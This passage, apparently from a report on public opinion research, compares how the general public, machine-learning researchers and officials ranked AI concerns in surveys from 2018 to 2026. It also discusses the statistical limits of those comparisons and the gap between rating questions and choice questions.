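The likelihood ratings from 2018 and 2023 wouldn't be fully comparable even if the wording were identical, because "the next 10 years" runs to 2028 for people surveyed in 2018 and to 2033 for those surveyed in 2023. A higher rating in 2023 could mean that people had become more worried, or just that they thought problems were more likely in the later decade.

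The comparison also needs enough people per issue. Suppose that all 4,000 Americans in 2023 had rated five of the thirteen issues, as in 2018. Each issue would have about 1,540 raters, twice as many as before. To find out whether two issues had moved relative to each other, a researcher would compare the gap between them in 2018 with the gap in 2023. That calculation combines the sampling error of four averages:

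| Rating | Margin for a change in the gap | Spread of the thirteen issues in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | about 3.5 points | 14.3 points |
| Importance | about 0.09 | 0.15 |

With these numbers, a researcher could detect a 6-point rise in the rated likelihood of value alignment relative to surveillance, but only a very large shift in importance. A larger new survey would have limited benefit because it couldn't reduce the error in the 2018 averages. Even if pollsters had questioned every adult in the country in 2023, the margin of error for importance would still be about 0.07, more than twice the 2018 gap between data privacy and cyber attacks.

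Comparing the recontacted respondents' answers across the two surveys can cancel out some of this noise, since a person who tends to rate everything as important will probably do so both times. But only about 298 of the 775 (five-thirteenths) rated any given issue in 2018, and if the 2023 survey had again assigned issues at random, only about 115 would have rated it both times. Showing each person the same five issues as in 2018 would keep all 298. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two answers, this would reduce the margin of error for a change in one issue's importance from about 0.13 to about 0.08.

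## How other surveys rank the same concerns

The closest published repeat of the 2018 ratings comes from machine-learning researchers rather than the general public. Other pollsters have used different lists and questions, and both affect how the concerns rank. In 2018, for example, Americans rated technological unemployment among the least important of the thirteen issues, but in 2023 people in the United States and Britain picked unemployment more often than any other risk on a list of seven.

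### Researchers' ratings of the same thirteen issues

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, and 17 percent of the 3,030 people emailed answered at least part of it. Among the respondents, 430 each rated the importance of five randomly chosen issues, but not their likelihood. The question and the scale from 0 to 3 were the same as in 2018, except that a slider allowed answers such as 2.7.

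| Issue | Researchers' average (0–3) | Researchers' rank | US public's rank, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice bias | 2.59 | 1 | 8= |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2 | 4= |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.57 | 3 | 13 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 4 | 1 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 5 | 4= |
| Digital manipulation | 2.47 | 6= | 8= |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 6= | 3 |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.45 | 8 | 10= |
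| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 9 | 2 |
| Value alignment | 2.35 | 10 | 6 |
| Technological unemployment | 2.27 | 11 | 12 |
| Hiring bias | 2.18 | 12 | 7 |
| US–China competition | 1.77 | 13 | 10= |

Between 147 and 179 researchers rated each issue, so most of these averages have a margin of error of about 0.1. The top eight are too close to rank reliably, but the bottom three are clearly lower. The correlation between the researchers' averages and the public's is about 0.2, although the public's scores are so close together that chance alone would keep it low.

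The researchers ranked critical AI systems failure third, while the public ranked it last. The researchers' average rating was only 0.10 higher than the public's, about the same as the margin of error. The two groups differed more clearly in how they rated it relative to value alignment. Researchers rated critical failure 0.22 higher than value alignment, while the public rated it slightly lower. The importance question evidently doesn't always lead respondents to rank a catastrophe last. Researchers may have found the scenario less far-fetched than the public did, or given less weight to its low probability.

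The researchers' low score for US–China competition is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have considered the risk real but doubted that "tech companies and governments" could reduce it by managing it carefully. The wording may also have mattered, because "competition" sounds much milder than the 2018 survey's description, which called the issue an arms race and mentioned nuclear escalation.

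Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Europe rated surveillance 2.81 on average, compared with 2.10 for those with degrees from China. The groups had only 42 and 27 people, but the gap is about twice its margin of error. An American ranking may therefore be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

### Surveys with related questions

*AI for social good?* (Selwyn, Gallo Cordoba and colleagues, 2020) reports an April 2020 survey of 2,019 Australian adults. Some of its items were adapted from Zhang and Dafoe, including items in a section on challenges such as privacy, fairness and equality. The survey is useful evidence of Australian opinion, but it does not repeat the 2018 ratings because the items were adapted.

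For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Sophia Hatz, Dreksler, Zhang and Kevin Wei surveyed 524 local elected officials in the United States in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They asked what AI would do between 2025 and 2050 and which policies would help. Across the two surveys, 83 percent of officials expected more surveillance, 69 percent more misinformation and 64 percent weaker data security. These resemble the three issues that the public rated most likely in 2018. However, the officials did not rate the thirteen issues, and these figures are the shares of officials who expected each problem, while the public's ratings are average probabilities.

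The largest surveys in this field are mainly about trust. According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Nicole Gillespie and her colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The full report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that 52 percent were willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42 percent were willing to trust it in human resources. Americans in 2018 gave disease diagnosis and hiring bias almost equal importance. These findings are compatible, since a person can trust medical AI more than hiring software and still want both managed carefully.

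### Voters and researchers on eighteen risks

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI researchers about eighteen risks (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Each person rated all eighteen in random order, using one slider for likelihood "in the next decade or two" (0 to 100 percent) and another for impact on society ("negligible" to "catastrophic").

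Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than researchers did, and the difference was larger for harm. If researchers gave a risk an average of 50 out of 100, voters would give it an estimated average of about 58 for likelihood and 66 for harm, assuming the log-odds scale that such models normally use. Voters were particularly worried about misuse, such as terrorists building weapons with AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the voters were alarmist or the researchers complacent.

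Both samples are weak. The team emailed 8,000 researchers, and only 1.5 percent took part, so people with strong views about AI risk may be overrepresented. The voters came from an online recruitment platform and needed such heavy weighting that the 396 who passed the attention checks provide about as much information as a random sample of 140. The margin of error is about 8 points for a percentage near 50.

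The survey is still valuable because it separates likelihood from harm. A 2025 overview of public opinion research by Dreksler and colleagues lists eight risks that voters considered more than 50 percent likely on average: information warfare, loss of privacy, economic instability, the deterioration of knowledge, monopolies, terrorist AI weapons, cyber attacks, and bias. The four risks voters thought would do the most harm were terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons, the collapse of civilization, terrorist AI weapons, and human extinction. Both voters and researchers considered existential risks much less likely than the others but much more harmful.

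This fits Zhang and Dafoe's suggestion that Americans in 2018 rated a catastrophe as less important because it seemed improbable. On that account, people who can express doubt about likelihood in one answer use the other to say that extinction would be terrible. The answer scales could also explain the result, because the highest answer was "very important" in 2018 but "catastrophic" in 2023, which describes the end of civilization but few other outcomes.

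### Job loss, from twelfth place to first

In early 2023 the polling company Public First showed people in the United States and Britain seven possible risks of advanced AI and asked them to choose the most important. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in both countries chose increasing unemployment most often (44 percent of Americans and 49 percent of Britons), followed by more dangerous military robots (34 and 39 percent). Respondents must have been able to choose more than one, because the American shares for four of the seven risks add up to 115 percent.

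A UK government survey got a similar result with a different list. In August and September 2023, it asked British adults to choose up to three of nine risks, and 45 percent chose job displacement. Job loss seems to rank high whenever people have to choose among issues, and low when they rate the importance of each one separately.

| Survey | Task | Position of job loss |
|---|---|---|
| US public, 2018 | Estimate likelihood | 5th of 13 |
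| US public, 2018 | Rate importance from 0 to 3 | 12th of 13 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Rate importance from 0 to 3 | 11th of 13 |
| US and British public, early 2023 | Choose from a list | 1st of 7 |
| British public, August–September 2023 | Choose up to three | 1st of 9 |

The same opinions can put job loss near the bottom when people rate each issue and at the top when they choose a single greatest risk. Its move from near the bottom to the top within five years therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people became more concerned about it, whether because of ChatGPT or for another reason. Suppose that ten people rate four issues from 0 to 3. All ten give privacy, cyber attacks and surveillance a 3, while five give job loss a 3 and five give it a 2, so job loss has the lowest average rating. When each person then chooses a single greatest risk, the five who gave job loss a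 3 all choose it, perhaps because their own jobs are at stake. The other five divide their choices among the other issues, which makes job loss the most common choice.

| Issue | Average rating | People who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3.0 | 2 |
| Cyber attacks | 3.0 | 2 |
| Surveillance | 3.0 | 1 |
| Job loss | 2.5 | 5 |

Job loss has the lowest average rating but receives half the choices, even though nobody has changed their mind. A rating question measures how seriously people take an issue on average, while a choice question measures how many people put it ahead of every other option. The share who choose an issue also depends on what the other options are. If a pollster splits one popular risk into three similar ones, fewer people will choose each.

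Bias shows the opposite pattern. Americans in 2018 rated hiring bias about as important as most other issues, but only 14 percent of Britons in the government survey chose unfair outcomes from biased AI as one of the three greatest risks, which tied it for last place. People can agree that an issue needs careful management without ranking it in their top three.

The 2018 item also described an income guarantee, which some people may oppose even if they worry about unemployment. In the survey of local officials, 48 percent expected AI to reduce jobs in their community, while 17 percent expected it to increase them. Retraining had wide support, with 76 percent saying it would be beneficial, but 58 percent rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and only 24 percent favored it. If many members of the public held similar views in 2018, the item understated their concern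 about unemployment.

Monmouth University's pollsters asked Americans a related question twice, and repeating a question is the best way to detect a shift. In April 2015, 72 percent said that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. In January 2023, 73 percent did. So Americans were already pessimistic about jobs well before the 2018 survey, and about equally pessimistic in 2023, the year Public First published its results. But Monmouth's second poll took place only about two months after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't capture any later rise.

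### What people mean by concern

Many pollsters ask neither about likelihood nor about importance but about "concern" or "worry". In a 2023 poll of about 1,000 registered US voters by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, these shares were very or extremely concerned about each danger:

| Danger | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| AI used to hack personal data | 81% |
| AI used to hack government systems | 77% |
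| AI used to create a bioweapon | 75% |
| AI acting against human values or intentions | 70% |
| Racial or gender bias in AI | 56% |
| AI flying an unmanned military drone | 51% |
| AI causing human extinction | 50% |

Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers to such questions are usually ambiguous. Respondents may be saying how worried they are given how likely they think the harm is, or how worried they would be if it happened. They may also be thinking of themselves or of society as a whole.

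The ambiguity makes extinction's last place hard to interpret. Half of the voters may have thought extinction too unlikely to worry about, even though few people would call it a minor harm. Someone who puts the chance of a data breach at 80 percent and the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably worry more about the breach. The distinction between likelihood and severity matters to a government deciding what to prevent. Better evidence about a danger's likelihood could change the minds of people who underestimate it, but not of people who don't think the harm matters much.

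### Rankings from 2025 and 2026

Researchers at the Australian National University surveyed more than 12,000 people in two rounds, in November 2024 and July 2025. Respondents rated how serious each of 15 threats would be over the next decade. According to Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025), the use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses ranked first in July by the combined share of "major" and "moderate" answers.

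That looks like a reversal of earlier results. In 2018 Americans rated harmful consequences of AI as one of the two least likely of fifteen global risks. In early 2023 Public First found that 28 percent of Americans and 20 percent of Britons saw a real risk of AI causing a breakdown of civilization within fifty years, the lowest share for any risk on its list. But the Australian item describes a deliberate attack, which may make people think of hacking, and Americans rated cyber attacks near the top of the global risks in 2018. Some of the difference probably comes from the word "attack", and some may come from surveying a different country.

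The philanthropic foundation Minderoo (2026) published a ranking of ten technology issues by their importance to Australians. Digital privacy came first, the future of employment second and misinformation third. Artificial intelligence, listed as a separate issue, came eighth. AI is also part of the top three issues, so its low rank doesn't mean that Australians were relaxed about it. Privacy had also ranked first on importance in the United States in 2018, but employment ranked far higher in Australia than the income guarantee had in the United States.

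In the 17 countries that Gillespie's team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who felt at least moderately worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 percent, though this doesn't show which concerns grew most. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79 percent of people across all 47 countries were concerned about negative outcomes and that 43 percent had experienced or witnessed some. The 43 percent figure matters for comparisons with 2018, when respondents were mostly predicting problems they had not yet encountered.

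Experts have also produced a newer ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from around the world rated 24 risks. Even if companies and governments took practical precautions, the experts thought five of the risks had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes:

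- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the centralization of power

Machine-learning researchers ranked technological unemployment eleventh of thirteen issues in 2019. The newer result doesn't prove that experts changed their minds, because it comes from a different group, combines unemployment with inequality, and concerns the chance of a catastrophe. Environmental harm has no 2018 counterpart.

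### Concerns missing from the 2018 list

Respondents can only rate the issues that pollsters show them. In the British government's survey, 35 percent chose the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills, the second most common choice, which is not among the thirteen issues. Gillespie's team also recorded concern about losing human contact and becoming dependent on AI. Neither was an obvious issue to include in 2018, when few people had conversations with software or used it to write.

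Open questions avoid this limitation because people answer in their own words. In a survey of almost 15,000 German adults described by Dreksler and colleagues, the ethical concerns people raised most often were surveillance, privacy, and whether anyone can control AI. Few mentioned discrimination. When Minderoo (2025) explored what regulation Australians wanted, some suggested limits on children's use of AI, and many feared that young people would fail to develop important thinking skills. Others wanted AI companies to expand in a way that protected the environment.

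Electricity use is also missing from the 2018 list. When Public First offered it as one of seven risks in early 2023, 15 percent of Americans and 16 percent of Britons chose it, fewer than chose any other risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included an item on energy that October, but it described carbon emissions that destabilize the climate. Both items concern how much energy AI uses, so neither measures how many people worried about their household electricity bills.
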